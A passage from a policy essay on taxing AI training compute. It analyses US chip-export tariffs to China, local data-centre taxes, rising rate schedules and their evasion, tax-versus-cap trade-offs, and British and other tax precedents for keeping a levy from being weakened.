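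The harm to security could have been large. In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released files showing that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 580,000 H200s to Chinese companies. The H200 has the same raw computing speed as the H100, so each would perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second in training. Together, 580,000 of them could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about the size estimated for GPT-6 Astra, in seven weeks. The approvals were spread across several companies, so no single developer would have had all the chips. But McGuire warned that companies can combine large numbers of weaker chips into data centres able to train the most advanced models.

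The administration had other reasons to allow the sales. Trump's announcement promised to protect national security, create American jobs and preserve the country's lead in AI, and Huang said Trump saw the sales as an "opportunity for the United States". Officials also argued that Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei would lose customers, and that Chinese developers who used American chips would stay dependent on American technology. But Zongyuan Zoe Liu, another of the Council on Foreign Relations experts, expects China to buy foreign chips now, learn from them and replace them later.

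The third expert, Michael Horowitz, read the decision as a sign that officials who wanted a softer line on China were winning an argument inside the administration. None of the three experts presented revenue as the motive.

Nvidia was also lobbying hard. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reports that Teter led the campaign and that sources described several conversations a day with government officials. The company had more to gain than the treasury. In mid-2026 Nvidia kept about $75 of every $100 in sales after the cost of making its products. If that average applied to the H200 and the 25% tariff fell on the full sale price, $100 of sales to China would leave $50 for Nvidia and $25 for the government. At Trump's opening demand of 50%, Nvidia would have received $25 and the government $50.

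Nvidia would therefore still have made money on each chip at 50%, before other expenses, so a government interested only in revenue would have had good reason to hold out for more than 25%. That Trump settled for 25% suggests that the administration also wanted the sales for other reasons, or that it was easily persuaded.

The order of events also doesn't show that the money bought the permission. Nvidia said in its *NVDA Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that the government had begun reviewing H20 licences in late July, and the 15% deal became public in August. Officials may have demanded payment for a decision they had already made, or the prospect of payment may have helped them make it. Huang's testimony shows only that the president cared enough about the government's share to negotiate it personally. By the standard used for the historical cases, his testimony is good evidence of a fiscal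 motive but weak evidence that the motive decided the policy.

### What the government collected

The sums were small. The H20 deal brought Nvidia only about $60 million in revenue. The Chinese government then restricted purchases of the H200, and sales were slow to begin. In July 2026 the US official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

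Deliveries to the Chinese technology companies ByteDance and Tencent followed in August. Each company was understood to be allowed up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), citing Nvidia's call with analysts, reported that sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended in October.

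The table applies the agreed rate to Nvidia's licensed sales.

| Period | Nvidia's licensed sales to China | Rate | Most the government could have collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 to early 2026 (H20) | About $60 million | 15% | $9 million |
| Quarter to July 2026 (mainly H200) | Under $890 million | 25% | Under $223 million |
| Quarter to October 2026 (mainly H200) | $2.4 billion | 25% | $600 million |

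The total is at most about $830 million, roughly what the federal government spends in an hour. The true figure may be much lower. A tariff applies to the value of goods as they enter the country, which can be less than the final price, and Nvidia may never have paid the 15% share because its legality is in doubt. The table leaves out AMD.

The government had a financial stake in each chip, but the revenue was too small and irregular to depend on, so the episode can't show what a treasury would do after years of relying on the money. The potential revenue was much larger. Huang told the investigators that the Chinese market Nvidia had left was worth about $100 billion a year. A 25% share of that would be $25 billion, or roughly half a percent of federal revenue. By comparison, tobacco excise made up about 1.6% of New Zealand's tax revenue when its government repealed the country's smokefree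 law.

The tariff also did little to discourage Chinese companies from using compute. Nvidia told investors in August 2026 that it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to its customers, so the tariff reduced Nvidia's profit instead. Chinese buyers paid about the same for each chip as they would have without the tariff, and had no new reason to buy fewer chips or train smaller models.

Even if buyers had paid the tariff, it would have been small. At an assumed price of $25,000 a chip, it would be $6,250. A chip that trained models continuously for four years would perform about 5 × 10²² FLOP, so the tariff would come to about 12 cents per 10¹⁸ FLOP, compared with $1 in the earlier examples.

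### The controls tighten anyway

The events of November 2026 were the opposite of what a desire for revenue would predict. Nvidia said on 17 November that it was no longer shipping these chips to China, and it left them out of its sales forecast. Betz (2026) noted in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that the company still had US permission to sell them.

The US government also tightened its export controls from the middle of the month, according to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026). The new limits cover data centres in third countries that let Chinese customers use their chips remotely. If the 580,000 approved H200s had all sold for $25,000 each, the government's share would have been about $3.6 billion, and a treasury determined to collect that money would have pushed for more sales.

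This counter-evidence is real but limited. China was already holding back purchases, so the US government had less revenue to lose by the time it acted. Much of the trade it restricted probably brought in no tariff revenue either, because chips shipped directly from Asian factories to Malaysian data centres never enter the United States. Closing that route cost the treasury little and could have pushed some Chinese companies towards the taxed chips. The government has not yet had to choose between security and a large, steady income from chip sales.

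The sales also mattered little to Nvidia by then, since the $2.4 billion was about 2% of the $107.6 billion it earned from data-centre products that quarter. A company that earned half its revenue from China would probably have fought the new controls much harder, and it would have had the support of a treasury that received a quarter of the proceeds.

### Owning part of the company

The US government may acquire a broader interest in AI chips. Trump told the New York Post in late 2026 that he had thought about taking a stake in Nvidia, and White House officials considered the idea serious, according to reporting cited by Cameron. The government had already taken a stake of almost 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025.

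A 10% stake in Nvidia would earn the government around $600 million in dividends each quarter. Nvidia has about 24 billion shares and pays a quarterly dividend of 25 cents a share. The tariff could have raised at most about the same amount in the best quarter for sales to China.

The two sources of income give the government different interests. Tariff revenue grows only when China buys licensed chips, whereas dividends and the value of the shares depend on sales everywhere. A shareholder would lose from a cap on training compute in the United States, a slowdown agreed with China or a safety rule that made data centres harder to build. The shares would fall as soon as investors expected such a rule, long before anyone trained less, so ministers would see the loss while they were still deciding.

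A larger stake could make the government dependent on the revenue. Half of Nvidia's profit in the quarter to October was about $33 billion, or $131 billion a year at that rate. The government would not receive all of that in cash, because companies reinvest much of their profit, but it would receive enough for politicians to start planning around the money.

Some people defend public ownership because it would give citizens a share of the gains from AI. A government could also use its voting shares to press a company to be more careful. The record of state tobacco companies suggests that this second benefit depends on how the government arranges its institutions. An AI safety regulator that answered to the minister holding the shares would have the same conflict of interest as China's tobacco regulator.

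### Loudoun County's computers

Local governments depend on computing for revenue far more than national ones do. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the state legislature's research agency, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, examined five localities with established data-centre industries. Data centres' share of local revenue ranged from less than 1% to 31%. The highest share was in Loudoun County, west of Washington, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres.

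If revenue from data centres fell by a fifth, Loudoun would therefore lose about 6% of its total revenue, and would have to collect 9% more from everyone else to replace it. The data centre revenue pays for schools, police and lower taxes on homes. No chip tariff has come close to making a government this dependent on the revenue it raises.

The way the county taxes computers adds to the dependence. Loudoun has charged $4.15 a year for every $100 of assessed value on computer equipment. Suppose a company installs $1 billion of chips and the county values them at half their cost in the first year, then at ten percentage points less each year. The tax would be:

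| Year | Assessed value | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 million | $20.8 million |
| 2 | $400 million | $16.6 million |
| 3 | $300 million | $12.5 million |
| 4 | $200 million | $8.3 million |
| 5 | $100 million | $4.2 million |

Revenue from these chips falls by 80% in four years, even if they run at full capacity. The county therefore has to keep attracting new equipment to maintain its revenue. A pause in purchases would hurt its budget almost at once, but would barely affect revenue from a land tax. Loudoun had a shortfall of this kind in 2021, when data-centre revenue came in about $60 million below its forecast.

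Yet the county has also restricted new data centres. In March 2025 its elected supervisors ended developers' automatic right to build them on certain land, so new proposals there need a public hearing and a vote. Residents had complained about noise, power lines and the loss of open space. As with Norway's slot machines, a government gave up some revenue when voters wanted restraint. But the supervisors were limiting future growth, and the county kept the tax on existing data centres.

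State governments have done more to promote data centres, often while giving up tax revenue. More than 30 American states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. Virginia's exemption saved companies $928 million in fiscal year 2023, according to the commission. At northern Virginia's 6% sales tax rate, the exemption would save the owner of the $1 billion of chips in the example $60 million. Loudoun would collect nearly the same amount, $62 million, from those chips over five years.

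The exemptions count against the theory that states promote data centres to raise revenue. States that exempt chips from sales tax still promote data centres, even though they collect no sales tax when companies buy more chips. Competition for jobs and investment explains this better, although states still collect income tax from the people who build and run the sites. Virginia's newly approved tax on data-centre electricity will give the state a more direct financial stake, because its revenue will grow with each kilowatt-hour used.

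A levy on training compute would barely threaten Loudoun's budget, because companies could use the same chips for inference and the county would tax them as before. A cap on the number of chips or data centres would threaten it much more. Counties that depend on this tax revenue are therefore likely to oppose limits on hardware more strongly than limits on training runs.

### How the charges and proposals compare

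The table sets some of the main designs for an AI tax beside the charges that already exist.

| Measure | What it charges | Rate | Use of the money | When the government gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tariff on the H200 | Chips inspected on their way to China | 25% | General revenue | China buys more licensed chips |
| Loudoun's equipment tax | Value of computers in the county | 4.15% a year | Schools and other local services | Companies install new computers |
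| Stake in Nvidia | A share of the company's profits | Undecided | Undecided | Nvidia sells more chips anywhere |
| Ending data-centre tax breaks, as Democratic staff of the Senate Finance Committee propose | Investment in data centres | The ordinary tax rates, without the incentives | General revenue, unless Congress reserves it | Companies earn more from data centres |
| Token tax, such as the surcharge that Irwin and colleagues propose | Use of finished models | A surcharge on each sale | Dealing with AI's economic risks | Customers use more AI |
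| Levy in the earlier examples | Training runs | $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP | Depends on the law | Companies train larger models |

Only the last row lists a charge on training compute, and that charge is illustrative. A government that adopted the others would have a financial interest in AI's growth but no new tool aimed at dangerous training runs.

Unlike the rest, ending the tax breaks would raise money partly by stopping a subsidy, so the government would no longer pay companies to do something it might later want to restrain. The government would still gain whenever the industry's taxable profits grew, as it does with any company.

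Some tax designs would make restricting AI more expensive for a government just when it most needed the revenue. Suppose a token tax started at 1% and rose by one percentage point for each point of unemployment above 4%. At 8% unemployment the rate would be 5%, and a rule that prevented $10 billion of AI sales would cost the treasury $500 million instead of $100 million. The higher rate would discourage companies from replacing workers with AI, and the revenue would arrive when the unemployed needed it. But their benefits would depend on AI sales, so a safety regulator who wanted to withdraw a dangerous model would face opposition from people with a strong moral claim to the money.

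### The case for leaving computing alone

Many economists oppose all these taxes on computing because companies use compute to make other things, and taxing what goes into production can make the whole economy less efficient. This objection applies whether or not governments come to depend on the revenue.

Suppose a company can process a batch of insurance claims with $90 of computing or $100 of clerical work. It chooses computing, which saves the economy $10. A $20 tax on the computing raises its cost to $110, so the company switches to clerical work. The economy loses the $10 saving, and the government collects nothing from the tax.

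Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed in *Optimal Taxation and Public Production* (1971) that, under certain conditions, a government that needs revenue should tax what people finally buy and leave companies free to choose the cheapest way to produce it. The result holds even when every available tax does some damage. Among other things, the government must be able to set taxes on consumer goods as it likes and tax away pure profits.

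The objection is stronger for compute than for most inputs, because so many industries use it. A tax on chips raises the cost of AI, and therefore of software and whatever the software helps to make. The economist Albrecht takes this side of the dispute, and Korinek and Lockwood use the same logic in their comparison with taxing steel. If labour taxes begin to fail, Korinek and Lockwood would turn first to consumption taxes, which collect money from what an automated economy produces without making it costlier to automate.

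Diamond and Mirrlees's result does not apply to an activity that harms people outside the transaction. If the $90 of computing also did $20 of harm to others, its true cost would be $110, and the company would be right to use clerical work instead. A safety levy relies on this exception, so the argument that computing is a productive input doesn't rule out the levy, though it does limit what the levy should cover. There is little reason to think that processing insurance claims threatens anyone's life, so a levy meant to reduce catastrophic risk should exempt it, which taxes on chips and electricity cannot do.

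### Would a fiscal emergency change the answer?

Some people who accept the productivity objection may still want a compute tax in an emergency. If AI took over many jobs within a few years, wage tax revenue could fall before a government could introduce a new consumption tax. The United States has no national sales tax, and creating one would take years of legislation and administration. Large computing companies are easier to tax because they are few and easy to find. Even if a compute tax damaged growth, it could be better than failing to pay pensions.

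This is a reasonable argument for taxing computing as a whole, but it doesn't work for a levy on training. US payroll taxes raise roughly $1.7 trillion a year. Replacing a tenth of that at $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP would require taxing 1.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP of training a year, or about 170 runs the size of GPT-6 Astra. The government could raise the rate enormously, but that would probably drive away much of the revenue. Otherwise, it would have to rely on a huge increase in training, which the levy is meant to prevent, or extend the tax to inference.

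An emergency tax would also create the strongest dependence on revenue, because the government would have no other way to pay for essential programmes. If the tax fell on training, every limit on training would threaten funding for programmes such as pensions.

Korinek and Lockwood's later tax, on AI systems that accumulate resources of their own, raises a related problem. In their theoretical work, they compare setting the rate to deciding how quickly to harvest a growing resource. If those resources grow by 20% a year, a government that leaves $10 billion untaxed can collect $12 billion from it a year later. Unless it needs the money urgently, it does better to wait. Waiting is sensible when the growth is safe, but the same calculation gives the government a reason to let the growth continue even when the growth itself is the danger.

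## How should the levy be charged, and who should set the rate?

A levy aimed at the most dangerous training should charge large runs more heavily than small ones, and its rate has to keep up with an industry that changes every few months. A competent drafter could write both features into a law, but keeping them there is harder because every later government can change the rate and some will want to.

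### A rate that rises with size

Suppose the first 10²⁶ FLOP of a training run are free. Each 10¹⁸ FLOP beyond that costs $0.50 until the run reaches 10²⁷ FLOP, and $2 from then on. A run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice the size estimated for GPT-6 Astra, then owes two sums:

(10²⁷ − 10²⁶) / 10¹⁸ × $0.50 = $450 million

(2 × 10²⁷ − 10²⁷) / 10¹⁸ × $2 = $2 billion

The total is $2.45 billion. The table compares this schedule with the flat rate of $1 used so far. The last column uses the late-2026 rental price of Nvidia's B200 chips.

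| Size of run (FLOP) | Levy at a flat $1 | Levy under the rising schedule | Rising levy as a share of hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | $100 million | $0 | 0% |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | $500 million | $200 million | 14% |
| 10²⁷ | $1 billion | $450 million | 15% |
| 2 × 10²⁷ | $2 billion | $2.45 billion | 42% |
| 5 × 10²⁷ | $5 billion | $8.45 billion | 57% |

A developer deciding whether to enlarge a run considers the charge on each additional FLOP, not the average charge. The schedule adds 17% to the hardware cost of each additional FLOP below 10²⁷ FLOP and 68% above that threshold. With an elasticity of 1, a developer that had planned a run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP would cut it by about 40%, compared with 25% under the flat rate.

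Each higher rate applies only to the FLOP above its threshold. If crossing 10²⁷ FLOP made the $2 rate apply to everything above the exempt amount, the bill would jump from $450 million to $1.8 billion, and developers would stop just short of the threshold or report that they had. Such a jump makes sense only if officials have good reason to think the danger starts at 10²⁷ FLOP, which nobody has shown.

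The rising schedule also makes more of the government's revenue depend on the largest runs. If a regulator allowed the developer's first 10²⁷ FLOP but refused the second 10²⁷, the treasury would lose $2 billion, compared with $1 billion under the flat rate.

### Splitting runs and renting abroad

A schedule with an exempt amount rewards developers for making one run look like several. Two runs of 10²⁷ FLOP together owe $900 million, so a company that split a run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in half would save $1.55 billion. If it split the run into twenty runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, it would owe nothing. A developer could make a real division by finishing pretraining, saving the model, and reporting the subsequent reinforcement learning as a new run by a different subsidiary.

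The simplest remedy is to add up all the training that a company and its affiliates do in a year and apply the schedule to the total. This would also tax a developer that trains many models of 10²⁶ FLOP or less, as Anthropic did in 2026. For ten such models, the developer would owe $450 million instead of nothing.

Counting by company and year creates two problems. It charges twenty small models as much as one enormous model, although the enormous one is probably more dangerous. And a run that starts in October and ends in March gets two exempt amounts, so a developer that split 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP evenly between the two years would again owe $900 million. The law could fix the second problem by also adding up all the compute used to train each finished model, regardless of who did the training or when, and charging the developer on whichever total is higher. If a company bought a half-trained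 model, the compute already used to train it would then count toward the buyer's total.

Renting chips abroad is harder to stop. Even if the levy applies to whoever directs the training, or to every model sold in the country, the tax office still has to find out how much compute the developer used.

Cloud billing records would help. Suppose they show that a developer rented 100,000 B200s for 90 days. At the speeds assumed earlier, those chips could perform about 7 × 10²⁶ useful FLOP. If the developer declared 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training, an auditor would ask what the chips did the rest of the time. The law could treat any hours the developer cannot explain as training. It would also have to count the answers a model writes for grading during reinforcement learning as training, since on the chips they look just like inference.

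Companies that own their data centres have no cloud bill. A tax on AI chips would partly address this because, as *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy* observes, it would create "a tracking regime". Even a very small charge per chip would produce a register of how many chips each owner has, which an auditor would need. None of this works well against a foreign cloud company that refuses to share its records, and a higher rate gives companies more reason to use one.

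### Keeping up with better algorithms

Suppose better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability, from 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP this year to 10²⁷ next year. A flat rate would have to double to keep the charge on that capability the same. With a rising schedule, doubling the rates wouldn't be enough, because each compute threshold would now correspond to a more capable model.

| What the government changes | Levy on the same capability next year |
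|---|---|
| Nothing | $450 million |
| Doubles both rates | $900 million |
| Doubles both rates and halves both thresholds | $2.45 billion |

If the government does nothing, the charge falls by 82% in a year. By comparison, annual inflation of 3% would take 23 years to halve the value of a fixed tax.

A rule that fully offset better algorithms would become severe for the leading companies. If efficiency doubled every year for three years, the thresholds would fall to an eighth of their original size and the top rate would be $16. A run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP would then produce a far more capable model than it would today, and would owe about $30 billion. Anyone who wants to stop the frontier from advancing might accept that. A legislature that only wanted to slow it would have to let the charge on any given capability decline somewhat, and would do better to decide in advance how much than to let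 it decline through neglect.

Officials would also need a trustworthy measure of efficiency, and current estimates of how fast it improves range from almost no improvement to tenfold a year. A regulator could choose a reference capability, such as a fixed score on a secret set of tests, and publish each year the least compute known to achieve it. But developers would learn about improvements before the regulator and would have reason to keep quiet, since announcing them would raise their tax.

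### A tax or a cap?

A government could set the total amount of training compute and let the price adjust, instead of setting a price and seeing how much compute companies use. It might allow 10²⁸ FLOP of training a year, divide this into permits, and auction them.

The standard comparison comes from the economist Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). If officials knew exactly what compute was worth to developers, a tax and a cap could achieve the same result. They don't know, so with a tax they may get the wrong amount of training, and with a cap they may impose the wrong cost. Weitzman worked out which mistake is worse:

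advantage of a tax = σ² × (v − d) / 2v²

Here σ² is the variance of the officials' error about what a unit of compute is worth to developers, *v* is how fast that value falls as they use more, and *d* is how fast the harm from each additional unit rises. The tax is better than the cap when *v* is larger than *d*, and worse when *v* is smaller.

In the simple market used earlier, suppose the first unit of compute is worth either $120 or $80 to developers, with equal probability, and each further unit is worth $1 less than the one before. The government must choose between a tax of $60 per unit and a cap of 40 units before it learns which value is right. Developers would use 60 units under the tax if the value is high and 20 if it is low, but 40 under the cap in either case. The table shows how much worse off society is, on average, under each policy than if the government had known the value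 in advance.

| Harm from one more unit | Loss with a $60 tax | Loss with a cap of 40 units |
|---|---|---|
| Always $60 | $0 | $200 |
| $60 at 40 units, rising by $2 for each further unit | $267 | $67 |

If every unit of compute does the same harm, the tax rightly lets developers train more when training is worth more. If harm rises steeply as compute increases, using 60 units instead of 40 is a serious mistake, which the cap prevents.

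People who think AI becomes catastrophically dangerous beyond some level of capability seem to have a reason to prefer a cap, because harm would rise steeply at that point. But nobody knows where that point is. If it could be anywhere between 20 and 100 units of compute, each extra unit in that range adds a similar amount of expected harm, which restores some of the case for a tax. A cap on total compute also doesn't control the size of any one run, since a single company could buy most of the permits. A government worried about the largest models would also need to limit individual runs. Limiting each company's share of the permits would keep rich developers from buying them to shut out rivals.

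A tax raises more revenue whenever companies train more, which gives the treasury a reason to favor more training. A fixed cap removes that reason because total training can't grow, so revenue rises only if permits become more expensive. The revenue can still be large. In the market where the first unit is worth $100, a cap of 15 units makes each permit worth $85 and raises $1,275. If demand grew until the first unit was worth $200, the same 15 permits would sell for $185 each and raise $2,775, with no extra compute in use.

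Whoever sets the cap would then have a stronger reason to loosen it. Selling a sixteenth permit would bring in an extra $69 in the original market and $169 after demand had grown. But revenue in the original market peaks at 50 permits, so a treasury would oppose companies that wanted to raise a cap of 60 to 70. It would press for more permits only if the cap were below 50, and the cap matters most for safety when it is tight.

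Better algorithms weaken a cap too. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, a developer can do twice as much with the same 10²⁸ FLOP, and the government has to halve the cap to keep it equally strict.

### Taxes meant to shrink their own base

The United States once combined a tax with a cap that fell to zero. In the late 1980s it agreed with other countries to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It gave the few companies that made them allowances based on past output. Scarcity would raise the price, so these companies stood to make a windfall. From 1990 Congress taxed the chemicals, partly to capture that windfall. The tax on the most common CFCs rose from $1.37 a pound to $5.35 by 1995, and chemicals that destroyed more ozone carried a higher rate.

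American companies stopped making CFCs for most uses at the end of that year, and revenue from the tax dwindled. Congress could not easily have kept the money by letting production continue, because an international treaty and a separate law fixed the quantity. The tax encouraged users to switch early, and the phase-out eventually made them all switch, although smuggling was a problem. But CFC makers could also sell the substitutes, so the phase-out was easier for them to accept than a limit on training would be for a company that does little besides train AI.

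Britain's landfill tax had no such deadline. The government introduced it in 1996 to move waste towards recycling and other uses, then announced a series of yearly increases, called escalators, in the standard rate. The amount of waste taxed at this rate fell from 24.8 million tonnes in 2010–11 to 4.4 million in 2023–24, according to HM Treasury's *Consultation on Reform of Landfill Tax in England and Northern Ireland* (2025). Less polluting waste, such as soil and rubble, was taxed at a far lower rate with no escalator, and the amount fell only from 11 million to about 8 million tonnes.

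Landfill tax revenue fell from £919 million in 2015–16 to £486 million in 2024–25, partly because Wales set up its own tax in 2018. Britain's tax authority, HMRC, says in its *Environmental Taxes Bulletin commentary (March 2026)* (2026) that a shortfall "should not be considered a concern", because the tax exists to divert waste from landfill. Few tax authorities write about lost revenue this way, and it is easier for HMRC to do so because the sum is small, about 0.04% of government receipts.

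The fall in waste can't be attributed to the tax alone. In *Evaluation of the Landfill Tax on Environmental Outcomes* (2024), Ipsos and UCL Consultants estimated for HMRC that a 1% rise in the standard rate was associated with a 0.68% fall in the commercial and industrial waste sent to landfill, and a 2.7% fall for construction and demolition waste. They had no data from before the tax and only five years of data on these kinds of waste, so they describe associations, not proven effects. Over the same period, Britain was building incinerators and working towards legal targets for waste. The study found no consistent evidence that the tax increased recycling.

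Some of the waste was also still being dumped, with less tax paid than was due. In April 2025 the standard rate was £126.15 a tonne and the lower rate £4.05, so passing off ordinary rubbish as soil saved about £122 a tonne. In its consultation, HM Treasury attributes about half of the unpaid tax in 2022–23, before HMRC recovered any of it, to waste misdescribed in this way at authorised sites. According to *Tax gaps* (2026), HMRC estimates that 3.3% of landfill tax went unpaid in 2005–06 and 33.2% in 2024–25. These figures overstate the rise because they have included illegal dumps only since 2018, and HMRC rates their uncertainty as high. Its estimate for 2022–23 rose from £100 million to £210 million within about a year.

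The government proposed a single rate to end the misdescription. FCC Environment, a waste company, calculated that this would raise the tax on 1,000 tonnes of building-site soil from £4,000 to £126,000, Resource Media's *Tax retreat* reports. Quarry and construction firms objected too, and ministers dropped the plan in the 2025 Budget. They instead raised both rates by £4.60 in April 2026, according to *Landfill Tax rates* (2025). This more than doubled the lower rate but did not change the £122 difference between the two.

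A compute levy would create a similar boundary, with training taxed at up to $2 and inference not taxed at all. A small charge on inference would not remove the incentive to mislabel training, just as raising the lower rate of landfill tax did not remove the incentive to mislabel waste. The main protection would be records good enough to show what the chips were doing. Auditors would have far fewer sites to visit than landfill inspectors do.

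The British levy on sugary soft drinks had less trouble with measurement, because a drink's sugar content is easy to test. The government announced it in March 2016 and started charging in April 2018, at 18 pence a litre for drinks with at least 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres and 24 pence for those with at least 8 grams. Manufacturers used the two years to change their recipes. The average sugar content of the drinks it covered fell by almost half between 2015 and 2020. The levy raised about £240 million in its first year, less than half of the £520 million the government had first expected, because so many drinks were no longer subject to it.

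The UK soft-drinks levy is probably the best precedent for giving companies notice and a threshold to get under, but it is a little misleading as a guide to taxing AI. A company that cuts the sugar in a drink to 4.9 grams per 100 ml has removed some of the harm, whereas a developer that gets under 10²⁶ FLOP with a more efficient algorithm may have built the same dangerous model more cheaply. The levy also shows how easily inflation can erode a fixed rate, since the government left both rates unchanged for seven years, until April 2025.

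### Britain's frozen fuel duty

A schedule of future increases may not solve that problem, because governments can postpone or cancel the increases, as Britain's did with its duty on petrol and diesel. In 2011 fuel duty was due to rise every year until 2014–15 by inflation plus a penny a litre. The government cancelled the extra penny in that year's Budget and postponed the inflation rise. Later governments postponed or cancelled every rise that followed, according to *Fuel duties* (2025) by the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's official forecaster. In 2022 ministers cut the duty by 5 pence a litre for one year, and then kept renewing the cut. The duty is now 52.95 pence a litre, 5 pence less than in 2011.

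The latest rounds followed the same pattern. The 2025 Budget scheduled the 5-pence cut to end in three steps, starting in September 2026. In May 2026 the government put off the first two steps until January 2027, at a cost of about £200 million, according to the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Response to today’s announcement on road and fuel taxation* (2026). *Amended Fuel Duty rates* (2026) explained that the rates would then go up in January by law unless ministers acted. In October, HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) extended the cut for another six months and deferred the inflation increase to July 2027. It advertised the savings from the government's fuel-duty decisions as £230 for the average car driver.

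The need for revenue did not cause any of this. Fuel duty brings in £24 billion a year, 1.9% of all receipts, and the freezes from 2010–11 to 2026–27 cost £120 billion, according to an OBR estimate quoted in Business Motoring's *Autumn Budget 2025* (2025). Business Motoring adds that Treasury officials had drawn up proposals to end the 5-pence cut, but ministers feared a backlash from motorists. A government that badly needed the money still let the tax decline, because drivers see the price every week and each year's delay cost the government fairly little.

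Britain's forecasting rules made the delays easier. Parliament requires the OBR to assume that the government will do what it has announced, so each forecast counted revenue from future rises that nobody expected to happen. A chancellor could therefore cancel only the next rise, leave the later ones in the forecast, and still meet the borrowing rules on paper. In November 2025 the OBR warned that receipts would be £3.6 billion a year lower than forecast from 2027–28 if the freeze continued.

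The landfill escalator faced less resistance. Households rarely see the rate because landfill operators pay it and pass it on to councils and businesses, and these had other places to send much of their waste. In April 2025 the government raised the rates by more than current inflation to catch up with high inflation between 2022 and 2024, according to its notice of the change, *Landfill Tax*. The public wouldn't see a compute levy either, but AI developers would feel every increase, and they have easier access to ministers than landfill operators do.

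Delay in updating the rate would also erode a compute levy much faster than it eroded fuel duty, which declined gradually over fifteen years. If the levy were a flat rate per FLOP and efficiency doubled each year, the charge on a given capability would fall by three quarters after two years without an update.

### Binding later governments

No legislature can fully bind the next one. This is especially clear in the United States, where Congress can pass taxes by simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation. Faivre and Cen count this as an advantage of taxes, but the next majority could cut the levy in the same way. Reconciliation is meant for provisions that affect the budget, so creating an independent rate-setter might require a separate bill and more votes. The practical aim is therefore to make weakening the levy slower, more visible and less rewarding.

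**The law could raise the rate automatically when the world misses a safety target.** For example, the top rate might rise by half after any year in which the largest training run more than doubled in size. If runs kept growing fivefold a year, the $2 rate would pass $10 after four years. Switzerland has used such a rule for its carbon levy on heating fuels, which rose in steps from 12 francs a tonne in 2008 to 120 francs in 2022 as the country missed emissions targets. The last increase took effect months after voters rejected a new climate law.

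Tying each rise to a missed target gives voters a reason they can check, which fuel duty's scheduled rises do not. But the target has to measure the danger reasonably well. A rule based on the size of training runs would not raise the levy in a year when companies made dangerous progress through better algorithms alone.

An independent body could set the levy each year between a floor and a ceiling in the law, say $0.50 and $20, and the legislature could overrule it only by a recorded vote. Many countries let a central bank set interest rates because politicians facing an election are tempted to set them too low. Elected politicians choose the inflation target, and officials with fixed terms decide how to meet it. A similar arrangement suits the levy because its correct rate may double in a year, and ministers would otherwise have to decide at every budget whether to raise it, as they do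 with fuel duty.

The levy's rate-setter would be harder to judge than a central bank. Statisticians publish inflation every month, so everyone can see whether the bank has hit its target. Nobody can measure the risk of an AI catastrophe, so the rate-setter would be judged on estimates that reasonable people dispute. It would also depend on the developers for much of its data and probably some of its staff. It would therefore need a narrower task, such as keeping the charge on a reference capability constant. Power to set the rate also matters more than a right to advise on it, because governments can ignore advice. The OBR is independent and has pointed out the risk from the fuel-duty freeze in one forecast after another, but the freeze has continued.

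**The regulator could be outside the finance ministry.** In Tasmania, the minister who dropped the player card for gambling machines was responsible for both the budget and the gambling regulator. For AI, the tax office could count FLOP, which it has a financial reason to do well, while a separate regulator decided which runs to allow and the size of the cap. Formal separation would not be enough, because a finance minister could still put pressure on the regulator by cutting its budget.

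Keeping the finance ministry out of the decision altogether has a drawback. With fuel duty, Treasury officials were among the few people in government who wanted the tax to rise. If the treasury gains nothing from a compute levy, it will have less reason to oppose a ban on a dangerous training run, but also less reason to defend the rate when developers ask for a cut. An automatic rule or an independent rate-setter therefore matters more if the treasury can't keep the proceeds.

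A law could require official forecasts to assume the levy will raise nothing, and let the government count the money only after it arrives. A new cap on training would then not create a budget shortfall. New Zealand's experience suggests this can matter, because its previous government went ahead with the smokefree law in a year when the Treasury had accidentally left the lost tobacco revenue out of its forecasts.

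Asking forecasters to publish a number they know to be wrong is odd, and ministers would soon learn the real one. An honest version of the law would have forecasters publish the expected revenue separately and exclude it from the totals used to judge whether the government is keeping to its borrowing limits. Ministers could still change that law, but they would have to explain why they now wanted to count the money.

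**Expiry dates.** If the levy expired after five years, legislators would have to review it, but developers would know when to lobby and would only need to block renewal. Legislators could instead make every cut or exemption expire, but this offers little protection when renewing a cut is popular. Britain's 5-pence cut in fuel duty was introduced for one year and has stayed in place under several chancellors.

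An expiry date works better when the people who want to weaken the levy would lose if it expired. The law could forbid all runs above 10²⁷ FLOP unless a levy was in force and its rate had been reviewed within the past two years. If the levy lapsed, developers would lose the right to train their largest models, so they would have a reason to ask for its renewal. They would still lobby for a low rate, and a government might not enforce a ban that halted the country's leading companies overnight. But delay would hurt the companies paying the tax, whereas it has favoured British motorists for 15 years.

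## Where should the money go so that no treasury comes to need it?

Automatic increases and independent rate-setters can slow a government that wants to weaken the levy, but the use of the proceeds affects how many people want it weakened. Possible uses differ in how much the treasury gains when training grows, who else loses money when training falls, and who would defend the levy if developers campaigned for its repeal. Uses that give the treasury little to gain from training often leave the levy with few defenders.

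### Sweden's refunded charge

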